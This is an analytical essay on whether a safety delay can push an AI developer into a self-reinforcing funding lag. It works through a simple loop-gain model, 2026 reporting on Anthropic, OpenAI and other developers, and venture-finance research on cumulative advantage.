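Suppose Larch, the invented developer, delays its next model by two months for safety tests and tries to raise money in June. How far behind it seems depends on whether investors look before or after its rivals release new models. Larch will still look level in June if those releases come in July, but if they came in May, its model will be from the previous generation and investors may think it is half a year behind.

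Hobart points out that an AI company's brand depends on its best model, or on having the cheapest model that is good enough, so public opinion of it fluctuates. Larch could quickly lose its reputation as a leader, but could also regain it with one good release.

Investors who think Larch is falling behind will offer less for each share. If the owners refuse to give up more than a share d of the company, the most they can raise is

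M = V × d / (1 − d),

where V is the company's value before the new money. With d at 10%, M is a ninth of V, so a 20% lower valuation means a 20% smaller round. Owners who accept more dilution can protect the company's budget at their own expense. Anthropic's founders are in a good position to do this, since selling more ordinary shares doesn't cost them control.

Money that Larch fails to raise may go to a rival, which would widen the gap between them further. Fortune (2026) describes demand for Anthropic's May 2026 round as relentless, with investors afraid of missing out, and mentions speculation that an Anthropic listing could reduce investor demand for OpenAI, its less profitable rival. OpenAI lowered its asking price that autumn, but disappointing news about its revenue could alone explain the change.

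A smaller round leaves less money for compute, and most of the cuts will fall on research and training. Larch must pay for what it has already ordered, and it will want to keep serving customers because they bring in money straight away. If Anthropic had needed to cut its compute spending by 10% in the first half of 2026 without spending less on serving customers, its spending on future models would have fallen by about 12.5%.

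Each dollar also buys less compute when a developer can't commit to purchases years ahead. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and that this cost significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. That spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic had plenty of cash, but a developer with less might have to rent at short notice all the time. If that developer's budget fell by 10% and its compute cost 25% more, it would get 28% less compute.

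The belief that less compute means a weaker model dates back to Anthropic's founding. Hobart notes that four of its seven co-founders had written the "scaling laws" paper, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers use more compute, more data and larger networks. But each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so losing 5% of the compute for a training run should make little difference to the finished model.

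The loss may matter more for research, where compute limits how many ideas the staff can test. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI systems do more of the research that people do now, that work will need more compute, and a shortage could slow progress more than it used to.

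If Larch's next model is weaker than its rivals', the company will enter the following funding round more than two months behind, and the process can repeat.

### Staff, customers and suppliers

A developer that seems to be falling behind can also lose staff, customers and access to chips.

If Larch's value fell from $90 billion to $40 billion, an engineer's $2 million of shares would be worth about $0.9 million. Rivals can offer cash, or shares that are still rising. Karpf mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic with pay of around $400,000, and competitors who offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. People who leave Larch for a rival take their knowledge of its methods with them. A low share price has one advantage in hiring, since new employees get more shares for the same nominal pay and will do very well if the company recovers.

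Businesses that build products on a developer's models need it to survive and keep improving. If they doubt it will, they may sign shorter contracts or start testing a competitor's model. Anthropic has warned investors that customers could react similarly to a political dispute. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

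Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to the quality of the company's models, problems over data retention and possibly the time of year, not to the dispute.

When chips are scarce, suppliers can choose their customers and have reason to favour those that look likely to grow and pay their bills. They also provide credit. An analyst told Morningstar that Nvidia was in effect guaranteeing huge debts for OpenAI's expansion, and that OpenAI would buy Nvidia's chips in return. A supplier that lost confidence in a developer could cut off both credit and chips.

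The cloud companies have more complicated motives. Kedrosky notes that Anthropic leases much of its compute from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell competing AI services, and recalls Microsoft's old threat to cut off a software rival's "air supply". But suppliers can also lose a lot by abandoning a struggling customer. Cape Fear Advisors say that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which also owned part of the company. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would have lost an investment and one of its biggest customers.

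### A simple model of the loop

Some arithmetic can show how strong these effects must be before they matter. All the values below are illustrative.

Let v be the fraction of its funding that a developer loses for each month of lag, and let s be the share of its compute spending that depends on that funding. Each month of lag then cuts its compute by v × s. Let k be the number of months the developer would fall behind if it had no compute at all between one round and the next, and assume that smaller cuts cost proportionally less. The loop gain, which is the further lag that one month of lag causes through its effect on funding, is

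g = v × s × k.

For example, v could be 0.05, s 0.6 and k 6. A k of 6 would suit a developer that raises money every six months and makes no progress without compute. An s of 0.6 resembles OpenAI's position in 2025, when its revenue of $13.07 billion left about 62% of its costs uncovered, based on figures from Cape Fear Advisors. With these values, a month of lag reduces the developer's funding by 5% and its compute by 3%. The loop gain is 0.18, so each month of lag causes a further lag of five or six days.

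Now suppose that a safety delay puts the developer L = 1.5 months behind, or about six weeks. Assume that this lag persists, but that the effect of each smaller round lasts only until the next one. The lag after each round is then

new lag = L + g × (last round's lag).

With an initial lag L of 1.5 months and a feedback factor g of 0.18, the lag is 1.5 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 1.77 months after one round and 1.5 + 0.18 × 1.77, or about 1.82 months, after two. It stops growing when the new lag equals the old one, at L/(1 − g). Here that is 1.5/0.82, or about 1.83 months, so the loop adds about ten days to the initial six-week lag.

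The result is very different if investors react more strongly. If v = 0.25 and s = 0.8, with k still 6, then g = 1.2 and each month of lag causes another 1.2 months. The lag reaches 3.3 months after one round and 5.46 after two, and under the formula it would grow forever. But a developer can't lose more than all its outside money, which would add s × k = 4.8 months to the lag. The lag therefore stops at 6.3 months, although a company that had lost the funding for 80% of its compute would probably have sold itself or closed by then.

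The outcome is also worse if shortfalls accumulate, meaning that the developer never makes up the progress it lost after a smaller round and each new shortfall adds to the existing lag. The lag then grows by a factor of 1 + g every round, for any g above zero. With g = 0.18, a six-week lag grows to about 12 weeks after four rounds and about 31 weeks after ten.

| Lag in months | g = 0.18, shortfalls don't accumulate | g = 0.18, shortfalls accumulate | g = 1.2, shortfalls don't accumulate |
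|---|---|---|---|
| After the safety delay | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| After one round | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.30 |
| After two rounds | 1.82 | 2.09 | 5.46 |
| After three rounds | 1.83 | 2.46 | 6.30 (no outside money left) |
| After four rounds | 1.83 | 2.91 | 6.30 |

Developers can also catch up, for example by hiring from the leader or learning from published research. If shortfalls accumulate but the developer recovers a fraction c of its lag between rounds, the lag is multiplied by 1 + g − c each round. With g = 0.18, the lag shrinks if the developer recovers more than 18% of it per round.

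Other reactions can make the loop stronger. If the money Larch loses goes to a rival of the same size, the rival moves ahead by about as much as Larch falls behind. This doubles g to 0.36, and the 1.5-month lag settles at 2.34 months when shortfalls don't accumulate. Suppose each month of lag also scares away customers who provide 5% of revenue, and revenue pays for the other 40% of compute. This adds 0.05 × 0.4 × 6 = 0.12 to g, raising it to 0.48 and the final lag to 2.88 months. This calculation excludes customers who leave simply because a rival has a better model, since they would leave even if Larch had no outside investors.

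A developer that can pay for all its compute from revenue has an s of zero, so it has no funding loop. Anthropic was close to this position in the first half of 2026.

### When the loop would discourage caution

The loop would matter for safety only if investors noticed a developer lagging by just a month or two, could not tell whether the cause was caution or weakness, and gave the developer less money as a result.

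Short lags are hard to notice when companies release models at irregular intervals. A developer that has just launched a successful model could probably postpone the next one by six weeks without appearing to fall behind. The delay would be more noticeable if the company had promised a release date or a rival had just launched something better.

Investors may not believe a developer that says it delayed a model out of caution, but independent evaluators could confirm the reason. Amodei has proposed giving evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, and Anthropic has committed to providing it. Karpf doubts they would stay independent, because if they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm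 that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, and argues that such monitoring works only when a government enforces it.

If investors share these doubts, an evaluator's assurance will do little to support a company's valuation. Even investors who accept that a delay was a precaution may offer less, because they expect the company to delay again.

A fall in investor enthusiasm doesn't always mean a smaller round. Investors ordered several times the stock on sale in Anthropic's listing, so many institutions could have dropped out and the company would still have sold all of it. A developer with enough cash can also put off raising money until its next model is ready.

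Managers must decide whether to delay before they know how investors will react, so what they believe about the loop can matter as much as its real strength. If they think g is large, they may refuse every delay and so never find out that investors would have tolerated one. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, but a month later it postponed a training run on its own.

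## The view that revenue and abundant capital matter more than rank

Sceptics of the loop think a developer can fall a few months behind without losing much of its funding. Some argue that investors pay for revenue and regard the best model as a temporary advantage. Others point to the money available to developers that have no leading model, or to Google and Meta, which can buy compute with profits from their older businesses.

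### Revenue and the short life of a benchmark lead

PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, makes a detailed case for revenue. In a June 2026 note, it scored Anthropic at 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI at 4.8. It gave revenue quality the largest weight, 25%, and compute independence the smallest, 15%.

PitchBook did count model capability in the score, as evidence of how well a company could hold off its competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But PitchBook put more weight on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had 54% of the business market for AI coding. It wrote that benchmark leads have a "six- to 12-month half-life, but switching costs do not". Customers had built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it would take work.

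Over a two-month delay, Anthropic's lead of 10.6 points would shrink to 8.4 points with a six-month half-life, or to 9.4 with a twelve-month half-life. PitchBook gives no calculation behind its estimate, and real leads don't fade smoothly, since a rival's launch can erase one in a day. But if the estimate is roughly right, an investor who plans to hold shares for five years has little reason to pay extra for a lead, or to demand a discount from a developer that is behind this quarter.

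Margins matter far more than model rank in PitchBook's valuation of Anthropic. It put the company's fair value at $180–290 billion with a gross margin below 35%, and at $1.15–1.65 trillion with a margin of 55% or more. The two scenarios also assume different revenue in 2030, but neither includes an assumption about who will have the best model. PitchBook also estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending 40% more than a year earlier, even after accounting for lost customers. At that rate, the company would grow quickly even without new customers.

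Anthropic's prospectus weakened part of this case. In June, PitchBook had written that contracts kept Anthropic's customers from leaving, whereas consumer AI companies relied on habit, but many of those contracts turned out to be easy to leave. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. That equals four months of sales at the pace of the first half of 2026, and about 2% of what Anthropic had promised to spend on cloud services. The company has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel.

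A customer with the right to leave may still find it expensive to adapt and retest what it built on Claude. PitchBook's point about switching costs could therefore hold even though its point about contracts did not. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) describes a threat that has little to do with capability. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing. Anthropic would face that risk whether its model ranked first or third, and a training delay would do little to increase it.

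Believers in the loop can reply that revenue depends on expected rank, since businesses prefer a supplier whose models will keep improving. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that pledges by the two companies to slow down worried some start-ups that buy from them, though this is not yet evidence of lost sales. If such customers left, investors who watched only revenue would also value the developer less, a few months later than those who watched benchmarks.

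A slower pace might even be good business. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that calls for restraint from developers may be sincere, but thinks the developers would also benefit from time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid progress has created. Anthropic could save a lot by slowing down, because it spends far more on compute for future models than on serving customers.

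Those savings are safest if all developers slow down together. A company that stops alone also saves money, but its customers can compare its old model with a rival's new one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing development.

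### Money for developers without a leading model

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) reached a $32 billion valuation in April 2025 without a product, so its investors were not paying for existing revenue. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that even those investors had seen little of its research. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that June, and SSI refused.

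In June 2026, PitchBook scored SSI 2.3 and classed it as "Distressed". Nvidia invested in it the following month. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI as expecting the investment to multiply its compute tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the amount. *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* (Chen, 2026) relays a report of $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts the total at $7 billion. SSI had not released a model by the end of August, though Globes thought it might soon. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will release nothing to the public through 2028.

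Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, but it is not a leading one. The company itself admits that it is not the best, according to Constantin (2026) in *Thinking Machines Inkling*. By September the company was nevertheless discussing a new round at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That is over three times its 2025 valuation, but less than the $50 billion that, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, it was reportedly seeking in November 2025, before it had released any model of its own.

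Much of the new money would come from Nvidia, a supplier. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" from Nvidia and a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, starting early in 2027. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that the September talks were about $5–6 billion in all. In November the company was still preparing the round, and a third of its team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко's Russian-language article *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Nvidia gains from having many competing customers, so it has a reason to support developers that other investors might abandon.

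xAI had a different source of support in its founder, Elon Musk. SpaceX reportedly invested $2 billion in xAI in July 2025, and Tesla, Musk's car company, agreed to invest another $2 billion in January 2026. When SpaceX bought xAI the following month, with Musk on both sides of the deal, it paid 78 times xAI's annualized revenue, which PitchBook estimates at $3.2 billion. As part of SpaceX, xAI no longer has to persuade investors of its own place in the race.

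Musk's companies could buy chips for xAI, but they couldn't guarantee that xAI would have the best use for them. By mid-2026 SpaceX was renting Anthropic more than 220,000 of the chips in its Colossus data centre. A year's rent is more than four times xAI's annualized revenue. In October Anthropic's prospectus still listed SpaceX's AI business among its main suppliers. xAI had kept its funding without leading the frontier, but Anthropic, which had more customers, ended up using much of the compute.

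Believers in the loop can reasonably reply that SSI and Thinking Machines raised money because investors thought their founders might one day build the best models, which is a belief about future rank. They can also point out that SSI's money went straight into compute. These cases show that investors can form such a belief without a benchmark score, but they don't show that the belief is unimportant.

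The sums are also small compared with those of the leaders. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute for future models in early 2026, the $7 billion that SSI had raised in two years would have lasted just over four months. A developer can survive on that much, and perhaps find a cheaper method, but it can't match a leader's training runs. Survival may be enough for a company with a new idea, but it does little to help one that has already signed compute commitments on the scale of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

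### Investors who buy the whole field

Many investors own shares in several competing developers. Greenoaks led SSI's 2025 round and co-led Anthropic's May 2026 round. Sequoia has backed xAI, SSI and Anthropic. An investor who can't tell which developer will win may prefer to own all of them, as an index fund owns every large company on a stock exchange. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* treats this as a reason to doubt that one company will take the whole market. Axios expects most institutions to "effectively index" the big AI companies, but adds that "momentum matters at the margins".

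Rank can affect a large share of a developer's funding even when investors allocate most capital without regard to it. Suppose investors have $100 billion for three developers. They split $80 billion evenly and give the remaining $20 billion to whichever developer seems to be ahead. The leader gets $46.7 billion and the others get $26.7 billion each. A developer that slips from first place to second therefore loses 43% of its funding. It would still have $26.7 billion, but it would have to raise the missing $20 billion elsewhere or buy fewer chips.

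A real index fund buys in proportion to each company's market value rather than evenly, so when other investors push up the leader's price, the fund puts more of its next dollar into the leader. Index investors would make a company's funding steadier than if everyone chased the best model, but they would still follow prices set by those other investors.

### Google and Meta pay for much of their own compute

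Some developers don't need to persuade investors that they are ahead. Sarah Myers West, quoted by the AI Now Institute, which she helps lead, argues that the industry did not settle on very large models by accident. Cloud companies dominated AI research at the time and could bear the cost more easily than smaller rivals. Such a company can respond to a perceived lag by spending more.

Meta is the clearest example. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a disappointing reception, and critics objected that it had entered a specially tuned version in a popular preference ranking. Meta had already been losing researchers, and headlines in the *‘AI economics’ directory* describe its Llama team as "bleeding talent", with many joining Mistral. In June, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new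 AI group. Meta also offered rivals' researchers very large pay packages, and OpenAI's executives told staff that they were "recalibrating" pay in response.

Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast $115–135 billion for the year. The disappointment over Llama 4 can explain only part of this increase. Before the model came out, Meta already planned to spend $60–65 billion in 2025. Its competitors were also building more data centres, and some of the chips serve its advertising business. The Scale AI deal and the hiring campaign followed the disappointment more closely.

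The simple model of the loop can represent such a company with a negative loop gain. If the company raises its compute budget by 5% for each month of lag, and extra compute helps as much as an equal cut would hurt, then with k at 6, as before, the loop gain is −0.05 × 6 = −0.3. A lag of 1.5 months then shrinks to 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15 months. Meta's experience suggests this is optimistic, since by late 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

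Shareholders can object to the spending but may not be able to stop it. Meta's shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, after the company forecast another large rise in costs and reported a tax charge of about $16 billion. The spending continued, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls most of the votes.

Even these companies have begun to need outside money. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds the same week. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent, forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, more than the $165 billion in cash its operations generated in 2025. By June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios, which treated the plan as a threat to Anthropic's lead. But Google's investors can rely on profits from search advertising and cloud services, so a disappointing model should affect its financing terms much less than those of a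 company that sells only AI.

Developers that can fund themselves are less subject to the loop, but they make a delay more dangerous for rivals that depend on outside investors. Google can spend more to catch up if it falls behind, but OpenAI may have to spend less if it falls behind and investors lose interest, just as Google is spending more.

### Where the predictions differ

Rank and revenue usually rise and fall together, because better models attract customers. When a developer has both, a high valuation doesn't show which one investors were paying for. It is easier to tell when rank and revenue diverge, or when a developer loses rank and then needs money.

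| Event | If the loop is strong | If investors mainly pay for revenue | If capital is abundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer loses its lead, but sales grow as expected | Its valuation falls relative to its rivals' | Its valuation barely changes | Its price may fall, but it still raises what it needs |
| Sales disappoint, but its models still lead | Its valuation holds up fairly well | Its valuation falls | It still raises what it needs |
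| A developer announces a short safety delay and keeps its customers | It gets worse terms, then buys less compute | Its terms barely change | Its terms may worsen, but it buys as much compute as planned |
| A start-up has famous founders but no sales | It raises money if investors expect it to lead | It raises little | It raises money even if few investors expect it to lead |

The loop also predicts an order of events. Investors should lower a developer's valuation before its sales weaken, and the developer should buy less compute after it raises less money. If sales fall before the valuation does, revenue is the better explanation, although lost rank may have driven the customers away. If the valuation falls but compute purchases don't, the developer's lag has reduced the value of existing shareholders' stakes, and the loop has stopped before affecting compute.

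Google and Meta fund their own compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors. If that reliance turns a short lag into a long one, then after similar setbacks OpenAI and Anthropic should cut their compute spending or buy on worse terms, while Google and Meta should maintain or increase theirs. If all four keep spending as planned, investors' opinions of their rank are not limiting their spending.

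## Whether early funding success breeds later success: evidence from venture finance

A company that raises a lot of money and then does well may owe its success to the money, or investors may have spotted a good company early. The funding record of AI developers can't show which explanation is right, because the developers with the most money also tended to have good models. Researchers have separated the two explanations in studies of scientists, online fundraisers and venture-backed start-ups. None of these studies covers a frontier developer, so their results apply to frontier AI only where the same mechanism could operate among a few companies that raise tens of billions of dollars.

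### Help that recipients had not earned

Sociologists call it a Matthew effect when success brings further success regardless of merit. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) looked for one among early-career scientists in the Netherlands who had applied for a Veni research grant. They compared applicants whose review scores were just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. Applicants with such close scores should be about equally good, so the grant itself probably caused most of any later difference between them.

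*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that narrow winners later accumulated more than twice as much funding as narrow losers, partly because winners had more resources to put into new applications and partly because losers stopped competing. According to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were also 50% more likely to be professors at the start of 2018.

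Scientists in the United States who narrowly missed a grant fared better. *Early-career setback and future career impact* follows applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Over the next five years, those who just missed a grant received an average of $0.29 million less NIH money than those who just won one. In the five years after that, the gap disappeared, and the near-miss group performed better in its research. Rejection had driven some applicants out, leaving a more determined group, but that seems to explain only part of the advantage.

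In the simple model of the loop, the American scientists recovered from a lost grant faster than the loss compounded, and the Dutch scientists did not. Neither result can be used to estimate the loop gain for AI developers. Five years is a short time in a scientific career, but a frontier developer releases several generations of models in that time. A scientist can also stop applying for grants and keep a university job, while a developer with billions of dollars in compute commitments has to keep finding money or sell itself.

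Experiments can rule out differences in merit more completely. Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave early support to randomly chosen recipients on four websites. As Healy (2014) explains in *Success breeds success up to a point*, the support consisted of donations to Kickstarter projects, favourable ratings on the review site Epinions, awards for Wikipedia editors and signatures on Change.org petitions. It led to more support from strangers on the first three sites, but the effect on 200 petitions was not statistically significant.

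Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the petition test with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range in the number of signatures they added. This time, petitions given more signatures also attracted more from other people. But the effect was small, and *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* concludes that popularity counts may play only a minor role in such campaigns.

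*Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) reports that doubling initial funding did not double later success, and that help made the most difference to those who started with very little. A stranger on Kickstarter knows almost nothing about a project, so a first donation is useful information. Investors in OpenAI or Anthropic can see years of revenue and try the products. The experiments are therefore more relevant to a new company such as Safe Superintelligence, whose first $1 billion may have persuaded others to take it seriously, than to a developer that raises $50 billion instead of $60 billion.

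### Early luck among venture firms

Venture firms raise money from pension funds, universities and other institutions and invest it in start-ups. Some firms do well for decades. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, asked whether these firms stay ahead through skill or because early success gives them better opportunities. They studied US investments made between 1961 and 2008 and tracked outcomes through 2016. About one in five investments was in a company that eventually listed on a stock exchange.

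For each extra company that went public among a venture capital firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher, an increase of 8% relative to the average. Roughly half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of growth. Much of the persistence came from firms starting in a promising field and staying there.

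To test whether skill explained the rest, Nanda and colleagues looked at how other venture firms had done in the fields where a firm made its first ten investments. Those results predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own early record did, even though a firm's talent for choosing or advising particular start-ups can't explain the results of companies it never backed. Firms that succeeded early also showed no special ability to pick good fields when they moved into new ones.

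Early success did change which deals the firms could join. With each additional early exit (a listing or sale of the start-up), a firm became 7% to 8% less likely to invest alone and 8% to 14% more central in the network of firms that invest together. Successful firms also moved towards later rounds, where it is easier to tell which companies will do well. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained after the comparison within fields.

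The advantage faded by about the sixtieth company a firm backed, which an average firm reaches in its third or fourth fund. Some unsuccessful firms had dropped out by then, but the gap narrowed mostly because the surviving firms' results moved towards the average.

For the loop among AI developers, the mechanism matters more than the 8%. Founders can't easily tell which investors will be most useful, so they rely on reputation and may accept a lower price from a prestigious firm. Frontier developers are raising money rather than investing it, but they too depend on partners who choose whom to work with. A developer with a reputation for leading could get scarce chips or better investors that a rival offering the same price could not.

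Reputation matters less where anyone can buy shares. Nanda and colleagues use this to explain why mutual funds, which buy listed shares, show almost no lasting differences in performance. Now that Anthropic is listed, investors can buy its shares without its permission, but its chip suppliers still choose their customers. If reputation brings Anthropic a lasting advantage, it is now more likely to come through supply contracts than through the sale of shares.

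The study is also limited as evidence about investors' profits because it counts only exits. A firm with no more exits than its rivals might still earn more by putting extra money into its best companies.

### When investors fear that others will stay away

A start-up can fail because its current investors doubt that anyone will fund the next round, even if its technology is as promising as before. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017) and show mathematically when it can arise among rational investors.

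Suppose a start-up needs $100 million for each attempt at a technical problem. After an attempt, it has a 50% chance of finding a buyer, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing another $100 million. A buyer will pay $300 million if other investors are willing to fund the company, but only $100 million if they aren't, because the company then has no alternative to selling. The funding climate is either good or bad, with an 80% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Investors require a return of 10% per period. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use these values, without units, in their graphs.

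If investors could be sure that funding would always be available, the value V of the project, after subtracting the cost of the next attempt, would satisfy

V = (0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × V) / 1.1 − 100,

which gives V = $50 million. If the climate is good today but might turn bad, the expected sale price falls to $260 million, and the company can try again only if the climate stays good. Its value is then about $23 million. In a bad climate it is negative, so investors refuse to pay for another attempt.

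| Funding climate | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| Certain to stay good | $50 million |
| Good today, but might turn bad | $23 million |
| Bad today, but might recover | −$35 million |

The start-up's technology is the same in all three rows, but investors who expect others to stay away are right to do the same. A much stronger company would be worth funding even if others stayed away, and a much weaker one would not be worth funding even if others invested.

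Fear about the next round becomes self-fulfilling only if a bad climate also lowers the return on money invested today. If each attempt were worth its cost whatever happened later, today's investor would pay for one, the next investor would do the same, and the fear would prove groundless. Here, a bad climate lowers the return by reducing the sale price, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention that employees might also look for other jobs, or customers might delay their purchases.

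A frontier developer should therefore be much safer if its staff and customers would stay through a bad funding round.

A richer investor can't necessarily break the cycle. Even with enough money for two attempts, it will refuse to fund the second in a bad climate, because by then that would be a losing investment. Knowing this, it values the first attempt no more than other investors do. It could commit the money in advance, but then it couldn't withdraw if the first attempt revealed a problem. The option to withdraw is most valuable for the most experimental projects, so these are the hardest to protect.

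The conditions SoftBank and Amazon attached to their OpenAI investments preserved some of that freedom, but a poor benchmark score alone would not have let either investor withdraw.

In the model, an investor is safe from a bad funding climate only if it has enough capital to fund the company indefinitely. At a 10% rate of return, a project that costs $5 million a period would need $50 million. Anthropic was spending $19.4 billion a year on compute for future models in the first half of 2026. By the same calculation it would need $194 billion, and its cash in June plus the proceeds of its listing came to about $249 billion. But its spending is growing, and the same cash also has to support its compute commitments. Google is much better protected because it has profits from other businesses.

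### Booms and busts in the supply of money

Investors sometimes pay more for start-ups because they have more money to invest. In *Money chasing deals*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) found that inflows into venture funds raised the valuations of the funds' new investments. To check whether better start-ups had instead caused both the inflows and the higher prices, they used money flowing into leveraged buyout funds, which buy established companies largely with debt. Institutions often decide on buyout and venture investments together, so their money can reach start-ups for reasons unrelated to how good the start-ups are.

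A doubling of inflows to venture funds raised valuations by between 7% and 21%, and the price changes did not appear related to whether the companies eventually succeeded. The effect was largest in the states with the most venture activity. If AI funding works in the same way, a large inflow of money should raise the valuations of several developers at once. A higher valuation in 2026 than in 2024 is therefore poor evidence that a developer has moved up in rank. Its valuation relative to rivals' is more informative, although new money may also favour developers that investors already know.

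A boom can also change which companies get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. They compared quarters in which investors funded many start-ups with quieter ones. A start-up funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt by the end of 2010, compared with 20% for one funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile).

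Among start-ups that reached the stock market, those funded in busy quarters were worth $54 million more at their listing, a substantial difference given that the median start-up that listed was worth $151 million. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. If investors had simply lowered their standards in busy periods, these survivors should have been worse. Investors seem instead to have made riskier bets, with more failures and bigger successes.

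The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared investments by the same venture firm in busy and quiet periods. Experienced firms made the larger gains, while inexperienced firms had many failures without clearly larger successes. When they used buyout fundraising, as Gompers and Lerner had done, they found an even stronger effect, which suggests that the supply of money itself encouraged the riskier bets. Their method would fail if investors put money into buyout funds because they expected riskier inventions two years later, but that seems unlikely.

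These findings support the view that abundant capital weakens the loop. In a boom, investors are more willing to back Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines without a leading model, and might similarly tolerate a delay at an established developer. After a bust, the same developer could find investors much less patient. Evidence from 2023 to 2026, when money for AI was mostly plentiful, may therefore understate how much falling behind would hurt a developer's fundraising in a later, tighter market. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, also stresses that booms and busts can affect which types of company investors fund and on what terms, regardless of the opportunities available.

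Start-ups spend much of their new money on staff. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) found that an increase in local venture funding led start-ups to hire more people, but that the jobs were shorter-lived. Workers who joined in hotter markets were more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years, and the scientists and engineers among them advanced more slowly over the next two to five years. A well-funded AI developer may similarly find it easier to hire researchers than to keep them, which would weaken the link between money and better models. But Bai did not study the few researchers whom frontier developers compete over, and they can leave one developer for another.

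An investor's losses elsewhere can also leave a healthy company without funding. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, examined companies outside information technology when the dot-com bubble burst. Their chance of raising another round fell more if their investors had backed internet start-ups.

In theory, healthy companies could have benefited when their investors' other companies failed, because an investor with a fixed amount to spend will put more into the companies that are still healthy. But large losses can also prevent an investor from raising its next fund, which leaves less for every company. Townsend's estimates suggest that the second effect was larger. In the extreme case, where a company's investors had backed only internet start-ups, the rate at which it raised new rounds fell by roughly half relative to a company whose investors had backed none.

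Nvidia has invested in several AI developers, and a slump in chip sales could leave it with less to invest in all of them. A setback at OpenAI alone, by contrast, might free some of Nvidia's money for Anthropic. Nvidia doesn't have to raise a new fund every few years, so it should cope with losses better than the venture firms Townsend studied. But its profits depend on the same industry as its investments, so both could fall together.

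### From share prices to investment

For the loop to work, a lower valuation has to change what a company does. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, tested this on listed US companies. They reasoned that a company that must sell shares to pay for a project should respond more strongly to its share price than one with plenty of cash, which can ignore a price it thinks is wrong. They ranked companies by their dependence on selling shares, using an index that is higher for those with little cash, low cash flow and a lot of debt. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

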